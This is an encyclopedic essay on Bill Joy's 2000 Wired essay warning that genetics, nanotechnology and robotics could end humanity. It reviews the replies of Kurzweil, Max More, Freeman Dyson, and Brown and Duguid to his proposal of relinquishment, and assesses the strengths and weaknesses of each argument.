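# Responses to Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and its influence on thinking about AI risk

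## What did Bill Joy argue, and how did the press and readers react?

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, was the cover story of the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, including intelligent machines, could end the human species. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous work in these fields, which he called relinquishment. Inventors, philosophers and social scientists published replies over the following year. Later writers on existential risks, meaning risks that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, have adopted some of Joy's ideas and rejected others.

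Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded in 1982. He had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped develop the programming language Java, and co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. He first presented the argument to a small audience at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. The text of that talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), already contains his central worry that powerful new technologies would be harder to control than twentieth-century weapons because they would be small, portable and usable by small groups. The talk ends with a plea for discussion, and Joy added relinquishment only when he expanded it for *Wired*.

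### The argument

The essay begins with a chance meeting in autumn 1998. Joy was sitting in a hotel bar after a conference with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that people would merge with robots or become them. Searle answered that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such talk as science fiction, and it unsettled him to hear it from someone whose record he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

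In the book, Joy found a passage describing two possible futures. In one, people voluntarily let machines make their decisions because the machines decide better, until the system is so complicated that switching it off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Joy turned the page and learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but, as Markoff (2000) reported in The New York Times, he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

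Kaczynski's passage concerns dependence on machines, but most of Joy's own case rests on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, whereas an organism or machine that copies itself can do harm far out of proportion to the act that released it. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy compared the process to influenza, which takes over part of the body to make more of itself and then passes to the next person. He saw a factory that makes bombs for someone else to set off as a different and more manageable kind of danger.

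Joy also argued that more people would become able to cause such harm. A nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large plants, and governments kept much of the relevant knowledge secret. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy shortened to GNR, were turning into branches of computing, and he expected the barrier to entry to fall with the price of computers until it disappeared. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, meaning mass harm that takes know-how but no rare materials or large facilities. He told Joel Garreau of the Washington Post that the problem would be "rogue individuals" rather than rogue states. Garreau (2000), *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, appeared in the Post two days before the essay went online.

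Joy gave a fuller list of the differences from nuclear technology in an interview, Salon's *Killjoy* (2000). There were seven:

- the speed of change
- the amplification that comes from self-replication
- the impossibility of recalling what someone has released
- commercial rather than military ownership
- cheap tools that anyone can have
- the blurring of machines and living things
- the difficulty of foreseeing any particular outcome

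Joy feared a different catastrophe from each of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In genetics, he feared a "white plague", an engineered disease that spreads widely and kills selectively. The name comes from a Frank Herbert novel. In nanotechnology, he feared gray goo, a hypothetical accident in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the biosphere. He took this idea from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and used it to argue that some accidents are too large to permit even once. In robotics, he feared machines that would exceed human intelligence and compete with people for resources.

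Joy thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes his reasoning that molecular electronics could keep computers improving at their accustomed rate for another thirty years, making them about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Joy thought this might be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that it was a small step from one such robot to a species that made improved copies of itself. Jim Davies, a graduate student in intelligent systems, attacked the inference in a letter to *Wired* that he later put on his own site (Davies, in *Letters to the Editor*). He pointed out that much of the best AI research did not even use all the computing power it had, and that a poor understanding of how intelligence works was holding it back. His objection challenges Joy's date but does not address the argument about engineered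 disease.

Joy was inconsistent about whom to fear. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies. But in the interview with Walker, also from 2000, he said that a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen outcome concerned him more than any megalomaniac. The inconsistency matters because keeping dangerous tools away from the public would not prevent an accident inside a respectable company.

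To indicate how likely disaster was, Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had "a better than even chance" of coming through. Kurzweil meant this as optimism, but Joy's point was that even an optimist's figure allowed for a very large chance of failure. Both estimates are weak evidence because they are personal judgments rather than calculations from the properties of GNR. Joy also didn't mention that Leslie's estimate covers the next five centuries.

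### What Joy wanted people to give up

By relinquishment, Joy meant holding back the most dangerous technologies, and he proposed to do it by restricting the search for "certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted to limit only the technologies that were "too dangerous", not to end genetics or computing, and he told Salon that genetic engineers were doing "really good stuff". But he never said which kinds of knowledge he would limit. Much of the later quarrel over the remedy comes from readers who focused either on the narrow set of technologies or on the broad limit on knowledge.

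Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up its biological weapons unilaterally because such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had turned that decision into a treaty. Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but much larger and extending to private industry. Laboratories and companies would have to allow inspections, both online and on site, and would need new protection for their intellectual property in return. He admitted that this would reduce privacy and commercial freedom and that people would resist it. The model was weaker than he suggested, because the Convention bans the weapons without providing for routine inspections. In 2000 its members were still negotiating a protocol to add them.

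Joy thought inspection would not be enough, so he also asked scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on colleagues when necessary, whatever the personal consequences.

Joy was much vaguer about how relinquishment would work when reporters pressed him. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression, Joy began an answer about Sun as an ethical innovator, then broke off, saying "I'm trailing off here." He told Salon that unpublished patents might let a company profit from work on a dangerous virus without teaching everyone how to make it, then conceded that they might make things worse. He was firmer about what people might have to give up. According to a press report of a San Francisco forum in early 2001, which a subscriber posted to a mailing list as *Re: Bill Joy again*, he suggested that science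 might have to stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy could save a child from incurable cancer. This went well beyond a ban on weapons and gave critics some reason to read relinquishment broadly.

Joy settled on this remedy after rejecting two others. The first was to build defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body, and that developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. In the Walker interview he added that an attacker needs only one virus that works, while a defender has to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen. The second was to leave Earth. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be nearly everyone, and he expected the dangers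 to follow the colonists anyway.

### The newspapers

Garreau's article ran on 12 March 2000 and Markoff's on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale, so many people read about the essay before they could read it. Both reporters emphasized who had written it. Markoff wrote that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while nearly all technologists in the computer industry were optimistic. Garreau quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". In Canada, the Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) presented the essay as "a rare cry of caution" in the industry. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, the security engineer Peter Trei (2000) urged other engineers to take the essay seriously because Joy had "reputation capital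 to burn", though he feared its effect on freedom of research. That autumn, Kurzweil's *Promise + Peril* (2000) likewise observed that the warnings were not entirely new and that Joy's credibility had won them attention.

The essay also drew attention because *Wired*, which had made its name by celebrating new technology, put a warning of extinction on its cover. Virginia Postrel's review, *Joy, to the World*, calls the essay a "childish manifesto", credits the magazine with "a genius for publicity" and treats the cover story as a return of its hype machine. She had a point about the publicity. *Wired* later quoted The Times of London as reporting that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, but Joy had made that comparison himself, in his interview with Garreau, before the magazine was on sale.

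### Silicon Valley and Stanford

The response within the industry was cooler. *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000), a Wired News report of 5 April, quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who called relinquishment impossible, and foolish if other countries might develop the technology. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. "There has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry," Joy said, adding that ordinary people seemed to get the point more easily. He had sent the essay to a few hundred senior staff at Sun, and he told Salon that about 25 replied, all in support.

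Joy met several of his critics on 1 April 2000 at Stanford University, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The panel included Kurzweil, Merkle, Koza and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought it both inevitable and desirable that robots would replace human beings. Salon put the crowd at about 1,000, while an attendee's account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), gives 700 to 800.

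In the partial transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec gave the most direct answer to Joy's case. He compared the new dangers to dynamite. The knowledge of how to make it is everywhere, he argued, and societies have developed ways of coping, much as organisms evolved immune systems in response to pathogens. If someone released an engineered disease, there might be "considerable damage", but a thousand times as many people would then work against it. He also put the chance of stopping these technologies at essentially zero, because every small improvement gives one company an edge over another. The dynamite comparison is a weak answer to the strongest part of Joy's argument, because dynamite spreads only as fast as people choose to make it, and a defence that mobilises after the damage is no help if the first release is fatal. Moravec's point about incentives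 is harder to answer, and Joy had conceded much of it when he listed commercial ownership among the seven differences.

Accounts of the audience's reaction differ. Salon reported that the crowd liked Joy's call for limits but that his fellow scientists were unconvinced. The attendee who wrote for The Integrity Papers thought Merkle had won the audience over by promising a machine in every home that would make whatever its owner wanted. According to that writer, Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive and got no straight answer. The writer also reported that everyone laughed when Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development. Within half an hour, Kurzweil had conceded that some caution was probably wise.

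The reply by Sid Karin, director of a national supercomputing partnership, is typical of much of the professional response. On 14 July 2000 Karin (2000) wrote that he disagreed with most of Joy's analyses but that Joy had begun "an invaluable discussion". He asked why Joy had named only three technologies when computing itself already raised hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in small children. He wanted engineers to explain the benefits of their work as well as worry about it. He mentioned self-replication only to note that Joy thought it made the new technologies worse than the old weapons.

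### The letters

*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to readers' responses to Joy. A subscriber to the extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists (who hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death), counted 85 readers. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), dated 14 June, the subscriber expressed disappointment that they were mostly favourable to Joy, whom the list had harshly criticised.

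Many readers whose letters appeared in Wired's *Rants & Raves* praised Joy for speaking out without saying whether they accepted his warning. Ed Lazowska, chair of computer science at the University of Washington, wrote only "Extraordinary article." Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, thought that "maybe" everyone should spend more time on the issues. Others accepted the danger, including the physicist and Nobel laureate Mel Schwartz, who judged the problems more serious and closer at hand than most people imagined. A few thought the danger remote. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, remarked that nobody had yet produced a word processor without bugs.

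Hardly anyone defended relinquishment itself, though Charles Hoffacker, an Episcopal clergyman in Michigan, did so plainly. Gregory Stock of UCLA thought that only "an intrusive totalitarian solution" imposed on the whole world could seriously delay the technologies. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation predicted that a ban would drive nanotechnology underground and leave everyone else unprepared. The research analyst Trevor Goldstein found a contradiction in the essay, since Joy says that ideas cannot go back in the box and then proposes to limit the pursuit of knowledge. Joy could answer that he meant knowledge nobody has yet. Two scientists pointed to a milder precedent from the mid-1970s, when biologists paused their work on recombinant DNA and agreed on rules for containing it. One of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, thought Joy's article was more likely to create distrust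 than the trust such agreements need.

The letters are a poor measure of opinion, because the editors chose them from a larger pile and had every reason to show that their cover story mattered. They still help to explain a complaint that Joy repeated in 2001, that the technology industry had hardly responded. Many of its leading figures had written in. Eric Schmidt, then head of Novell, expected humanity to handle the threats. Jim Clark, the founder of Netscape, doubted that any group of scientists could be large enough to halt a line of research, though he offered to help Joy anyway. But no one in the industry proposed to stop doing anything. Kurzweil came nearest, with a letter saying that he and Joy differed only over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much to give up.

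## Why did Ray Kurzweil and Max More reject Joy's remedy?

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's warning. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recalled that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that in public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies would never work. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanomachines were at least ten years away, and probably more than twenty. He accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but rejected giving up whole fields of research, which he took Joy to want.

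### Kurzweil's case against giving up whole fields

Kurzweil first argued that nobody could give up a field such as nanotechnology because it is not separate from the rest of technology. Engineers in every branch make things smaller, and many unconnected projects were heading towards the scale of atoms. He also quoted Kaczynski, who had argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, since modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial economy. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were entangled and disagreed only about whether the whole was worth having. If Kaczynski was right, though, Kurzweil's own proposal to give up only the dangerous designs would fail too, because it requires separating the bad parts from the good.

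He also argued that relinquishment would deprive people of benefits, asking whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques. He said companies and countries that stopped would be committing "economic suicide". Joy knew about the commercial pressure, and Markoff reported that Joy doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. But that pressure only makes relinquishment harder to achieve, without making continued development any safer.

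Kurzweil's last argument was that a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology, likewise argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. The argument is strong for engineered disease, because a small hidden laboratory could use tools that already exist. It is weaker for self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody in 2000 knew how to build. If building them would take decades of work by countless projects, as Kurzweil believed, a few outlaws cut off from that work would probably not succeed alone.

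Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment instead, which means giving up specific dangerous designs while the field continues. For example, nanotechnologists would not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment, or self-replicating machines that carry their own replication codes.

### How the broadcast architecture works

The second example comes from Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher who had called Joy's relinquishment impossible. Most designs for self-replicating machines, from the mathematician John von Neumann onwards, resemble living things in that each machine carries a complete set of plans for itself. Merkle took the plans out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide the system into a constructor, which builds things, and a computer, which directs the building. Only the constructor has to be tiny, and only the constructor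 gets copied. The system then works like this:

1. One large computer under human control holds the plans and works out every movement needed to build an object.
2. The computer broadcasts these movements as simple instructions to a great many constructors, for instance as pressure waves in the liquid around them.
3. Each constructor carries out an instruction as it arrives, such as moving its arm one nanometre to the left, and stores no plans.
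4. If the object is another constructor, the new one has no plans either and depends on the same broadcast.
5. A constructor that drifts out of range, or whose broadcast stops, can build nothing.

Merkle called these constructors "gutless wonders". In Kurzweil's version, the central computer is a secure server that guards against unwanted replication. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) adds encryption of the instructions. Engineers could also make the machines depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that a stray machine would lack a necessary material as well as instructions.

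Kurzweil said that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology. Freitas and Merkle say that living cells already use it, since the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. Kurzweil was still right about safety, because a cell carries its transmitter inside it, so a microbe that escapes takes its instructions along. He hoped that nanotechnology would one day fix this by replacing DNA. Until then, the broadcast architecture doesn't protect against engineered disease, which is the danger he expected first.

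His other example was a guideline that the Foresight Institute was drafting before Joy's essay appeared. Merkle, Drexler and others began it at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000, and his suggestions included requiring developers to carry insurance. The version published that June contains the rule that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Its other rules include encrypting any onboard plans so that a copying error would scramble them, and programming machines with termination dates. Compliance was voluntary, and the group endorsed no treaty. By 2004 the Foresight Institute had gone further, asking that molecular manufacturing designs avoid self-replicating machines entirely, because factories of simpler tools could do the job. This supports fine-grained relinquishment,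 since it suggests that engineers could drop the most dangerous design and lose very little.

These rules protect against accidents by people who follow them. Jacobstein conceded that a determined group could, "with considerable difficulty", build replicators that spread in the wild. Freitas and Merkle therefore wanted national and international law to prohibit unsafe replicators, with defences against anyone who built them anyway. But this is also a worldwide ban, so the Foresight Institute's point about the 0.01 percent applies to it as well as to Joy's. Its advantage is that it is narrower, so fewer people would have a reason to break it. Kurzweil's plan would also have reduced privacy, as Joy had admitted his own would, because besides regulators and technical defences, Kurzweil wanted computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

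### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil took some comfort from how people had dealt with computer viruses. Viruses are artificial and copy themselves, and when they first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. People developed an "immune system" of defences in response, and Kurzweil put the remaining damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

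He gave no source for the figure. Even if it is right, it compares total damage with total benefit across thousands of separate incidents. That comparison works when each loss is small and the benefits continue afterwards, but not for a loss that would end the benefits too. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for much of his career, had already drawn this distinction in his essay. He wrote that runaway replication on a network disables a machine or takes down a service, whereas the new technologies could do the same kind of damage to the physical world.

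Kurzweil anticipated the objection and thought it supported his case. He argued that people release computer viruses casually, and others respond casually, because the viruses rarely kill anyone. Fewer people would release something lethal, and the response to it would be "vastly more intense". Both claims are plausible, but Joy's argument requires only one person willing to do it, and an intense response helps only if it comes in time. Antivirus companies in 2000 mostly had to catch a new virus before they could update their software to recognise it, so some computers were always infected first and their owners restored them from backups. Even if a much stronger effort reduced the chance of an unrecoverable disaster to one in a thousand each year, the chance over a century would be nearly 10 percent. The analogy is reasonable for attacks that a society can survive and learn from, which may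 well include most engineered diseases, but it fails for gray goo or a plague that leaves nobody to improve the defences.

### Max More's two charges

Max More, a philosopher who led the transhumanist Extropy Institute, was much harsher about Joy. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dated 7 May, he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". More's press release of 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as partners in the rebuttal.

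On the first charge, More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no hope of policing every company and hidden group. He supported Kurzweil's fine-grained measures but pointed out that careless or hostile developers would ignore those too. He therefore concluded that open societies should speed up, because if only responsible people held back, they would be disarming themselves. He hoped that Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of the new technologies. Merkle argued similarly when the Foresight Institute (2000) released its guidelines, saying that vigorous research in democracies would pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes.

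More's disarmament argument assumes, without defending the claim, that whoever has the most advanced technology can use it to stop an attack. Joy had denied this when he rejected defensive shields. If Joy was right, a country that developed the technology first could retaliate but would have little protection, and others could copy its discoveries. More's conclusion is much more persuasive for technologies where defence is possible, but he would have had to say which those are.

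On the second charge, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that if reason cannot settle whether God exists, belief is the better bet, because believers give up little and may gain eternity in heaven, while disbelievers gain little and risk eternity in hell. More thought that Joy had replaced hell with extinction and then biased the comparison by assuming that relinquishment would work and would require little sacrifice. More thought that relinquishment had practically no chance of success and that a partial version would make disaster more likely.

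The comparison with Pascal is only partly right. Pascal's argument is suspect mainly because an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however tiny. The estimates of extinction risk that Joy cited were far from tiny, and probabilities that high can justify large sacrifices without an infinite stake. More's point about the downsides of Joy's remedy was stronger, because Joy listed the benefits of the new technologies but never weighed what people would lose by waiting for them.

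More thought the loss would be enormous. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", a disaster that people overlook because it happens to one person at a time, and he argued that delaying the technologies that might end it was complicity in those deaths. Three years later, Kurzweil (2003) made a milder version of the argument to Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, describing a "moral imperative" to continue the pursuit of knowledge because so much suffering remained. Anyone arguing for slower medical research has to count the deaths that delay would cause. But extinction would kill the same patients, along with everyone else, and would also prevent the cures. The harm from delay also depends on what people give up. A ban on machines that replicate in the wild would delay few treatments, while a ban on genetic engineering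 would delay many.

More's last ethical claim doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might still be the wrong choice, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and valued knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. Transhumanists also disagreed with Joy about what had to survive. A subscriber to the extropians mailing list explained in March 2000 that its members would not support a world of gray goo, but that many accepted a future in which humanity became entirely nonbiological. Joy thought that people who became machines might lose their humanity in the process, and no fact about nanotechnology could settle that disagreement. Still, knowledge and self-improvement need someone alive to pursue them, so More's values also give him a strong reason to avoid extinction. And anyone who accepts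 a higher risk of extinction for the sake of progress is accepting it for everyone else too.

More took some of the dangers seriously. He thought genetic engineering insignificant next to nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence, which is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's ordering, in which engineered pathogens came first. More therefore had little to say about the most immediate of Joy's fears. He granted that people had to go on working on the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". His answer was for people to absorb the new machines into their bodies and organisations as quickly as possible, so that humans and machines would never become rivals.

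Max More was also careless with Joy's text. He wrote that Joy's alarm began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, but the other speaker was John Searle. He complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's scenario of people gradually merging with machines, but Joy does discuss it and asks whether the result would still be human. These mistakes are embarrassing because More's essay begins by scolding Joy for not doing the reading, but they don't damage his main arguments.

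### Did they attack a broader ban than Joy proposed?

Kurzweil and More were mostly rejecting a broader remedy than the one Joy had proposed. Kurzweil described relinquishment as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research". More described it as giving up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, "and all associated fields". In his essay, Joy wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). He also wrote that golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, and that his main worry about genetic engineering was a plague. In 2001, after both critics had published, he suggested that science might have to stop manipulating genes altogether.

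Joy is partly to blame for his critics' reading, because he never specified which work to give up and which to keep. Their reading is also fairer for robotics than for genetics. A biologist can give up work on a plague and still work on golden rice. In robotics, Joy feared the same thing many researchers hoped to build, intelligence greater than a human's, and neither Joy nor Kurzweil named a design that would keep the benefit and remove the danger.

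Even on the narrowest reading, Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about what to give up. Kurzweil wanted engineers to give up particular machines while the science behind them continued. Joy also wanted to limit certain knowledge, because he feared knowledge-enabled mass destruction. If that fear was justified, rules about what engineers may build would come too late.

### Biological weapons as a precedent

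Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons. Freeman Dyson discussed it in a debate with Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, and published his side of the debate in "The Future Needs Us!", an essay in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. According to Dyson, the biologist Matthew Meselson persuaded Henry Kissinger, who then persuaded President Nixon, that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy did, because the country had no plausible use for them and terrorists might steal them. Nixon ended the programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, Britain soon followed, and a treaty banning biological weapons came in 1972.

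The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then violated it on a large scale until the country collapsed in 1991, developing new weapons and building up stockpiles. Joy's essay doesn't mention this, although Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, had acknowledged the programme in 1992. Dyson added that Russia had never given convincing evidence that the work had stopped.

This is a very good example of the cheating More predicted, but the harm that his disarmament argument predicts is harder to find. The United States had given up weapons that it did not expect to use, it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union is not known to have used its stockpile against the United States. Dyson thought the world "far better off" with the treaty even if nobody could verify compliance, because without it no country would have legal grounds to complain about another's programme.

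The biological weapons treaty is too weak a precedent for Joy's remedy. A treaty that makes such weapons rarer is well worth having, but if one release could end the species, a treaty that a major power broke in secret for nearly two decades is not enough. Biological weapons were also easier to ban because they had no commercial market, whereas Joy himself said that the new technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

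### Where the critics and Joy came closer

Dyson agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and objected, like Kurzweil, to the remedy. He quoted a five-step programme that Joy had published in the Washington Post:

- an oath for scientists, technologists and corporate leaders
- an international body to examine new dangers in public
- stricter liability, enforced through insurance
- international control of technologies too dangerous to sell
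- relinquishment of those so dangerous that they should never be available

This plan is more graduated than the one Kurzweil and More had attacked, since it reserves relinquishment for the worst cases. Dyson still called the last two steps censorship. He compared them to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England, when people had good reason to think that religious books could lead to war. The poet John Milton had argued in 1644 that the state should punish a book only after it had done harm, and Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument. But punishment after the harm would be impossible if an experiment ended the species, because nobody would be left to carry it out.

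Dyson did not apply Milton's rule consistently either. The precedent he admired most, which he had raised in his letter to *Wired*, was the pause in recombinant DNA work that Maxine Singer and Paul Berg had called for. Researchers around the world stopped for ten months while two international conferences wrote rules, which forbade the most dangerous experiments before they had harmed anyone. Dyson reported no serious health hazard from the experiments in the following twenty-five years. So he accepted that some experiments should never take place, provided that scientists rather than governments made the decision.

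Kurzweil and Joy were on the same side in October 2005. Two teams of scientists had just reconstructed the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) quotes him on 9 October calling this "extremely dangerous" and asking for the data to be removed. On 17 October he and Joy published a joint article in the New York Times. In the passage the Foresight Institute quotes, they called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological viruses.

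Kurzweil and Joy had both changed their positions. Kurzweil's examples in 2000 were machines that engineers should not build, but he was now asking scientists to withhold knowledge, as Joy had wanted. Joy was now asking for a huge programme of defence, although he had written in 2000 that genetic engineering was too powerful to defend against in the time available. They could easily agree on this case because it concerned complete instructions for making one pathogen known to be deadly, and they could oppose publishing them without opposing genetics. The case also illustrated the problem Joy had described in his essay, because the genome was already public and anyone who wanted a copy could have made one.

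## Why did John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid think the danger was overstated?

Kurzweil and More accepted that dangerous versions of these technologies could arrive. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought Joy had exaggerated the danger because he left society out of his forecast. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto Research Center, and Duguid was a researcher in social and cultural studies at the University of California, Berkeley. Their *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) appeared in The Industry Standard, a business magazine, on 13 April, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science later reprinted it. They also published a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001).

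Brown and Duguid accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They argued that he focused on the technology and missed the governments, courts, markets, professional networks and protest movements that redirect it. Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid answered that these social forces already acted as brakes.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

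Their main example was nuclear power. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium-235 would heat and light people's homes, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Brown and Duguid credited environmentalists, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties with slowing the industry "to a crawl". In the longer version, they also cited unforeseen technical problems and the interests of gas and coal producers.

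The example shows that experts who look only at a technology can be wrong by a factor of forty. It is weaker evidence that society could stop what Joy feared. A nuclear power plant is large and expensive, so neighbours can object before it opens, but Joy worried about technologies that need no large facilities.

Genetically modified crops were their most recent case. The industry looked unstoppable in early 1999, but a year later Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, Cargill faced protests against its patents, and consumers were boycotting modified food. The longer version includes StarLink, a modified corn that contaminated other crops. Aventis, which owned it, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, and the contamination was costing the company hundreds of millions.

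The backlash against genetically modified food is good evidence that companies retreat when customers refuse to buy, and Joy had underrated that pressure when he listed commercial ownership among his reasons for alarm. But it would not stop someone making a plague, who has no customers to lose. The backlash was also less decisive than it looked. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of the industry who said food biotechnology "is dead", yet farmers in North and South America went on to plant modified crops on an enormous scale.

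### "1, 2, 3 . . . a million"

Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists assume all the later steps are trivial once someone has taken the first. They found three such leaps in Joy's essay: from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species.

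Brown and Duguid knew the nanotechnology work firsthand, because Merkle and Drexler had worked with them at Xerox. Merkle and Drexler had built design software and used it to simulate molecular machines. Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations proved such machines possible in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from a simulation to a working system. They thought useful systems were probably decades away.

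They were even more doubtful about robots, which could not learn in any significant way and so could not acquire common sense. In 2000 they wrote that computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills. In 2001 they softened this to "almost as far". They thought robots' greatest handicap was having no social life, since people learn to speak and think among other people. Artificial life would therefore not threaten society until machines could take a class, survive a committee meeting or pass a law. They also cited a poll at Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

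### Does self-replication have limits?

The first version of the reply barely discussed self-replication, which was the centre of Joy's case. In the longer version, Brown and Duguid argued that every organism or machine depends on its surroundings to replicate, and that people can change those surroundings, as they did by introducing sanitary codes and encouraging handwashing. A virus that kills too efficiently also destroys the hosts it needs, and human survivors can organise against it. Replicating machines would start out weak and depend on special environments that engineers built for them.

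The argument is strong for nanomachines. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five abilities that a single tiny gray goo machine would need: moving around, keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying its own plans, digesting whatever it found, and building copies. The argument is much weaker for disease. Evolution works against a virus that runs out of hosts, but a person who designs a virus may not care whether it survives afterwards. A long period without symptoms could also let a lethal virus spread widely before anyone organised a response.

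Brown and Duguid cited the economist Thomas Malthus to show that overestimating a threat can do harm. Malthus's reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. Population grew only about sixfold, and food production kept pace. His argument had helped justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerated fears of technology could similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury. Their concern is reasonable for both Joy's inspections and Kurzweil's computer-assisted surveillance.

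### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Brown and Duguid were still glad Joy had raised the alarm. They called warnings like his "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because a society that hears the warning can act to prevent the disaster. In 2000 their examples were Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells. In 2001 they used the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer is the better example, because by their own account Malthus was wrong about farming and family size, so his prediction would have failed even if nobody had heeded it.

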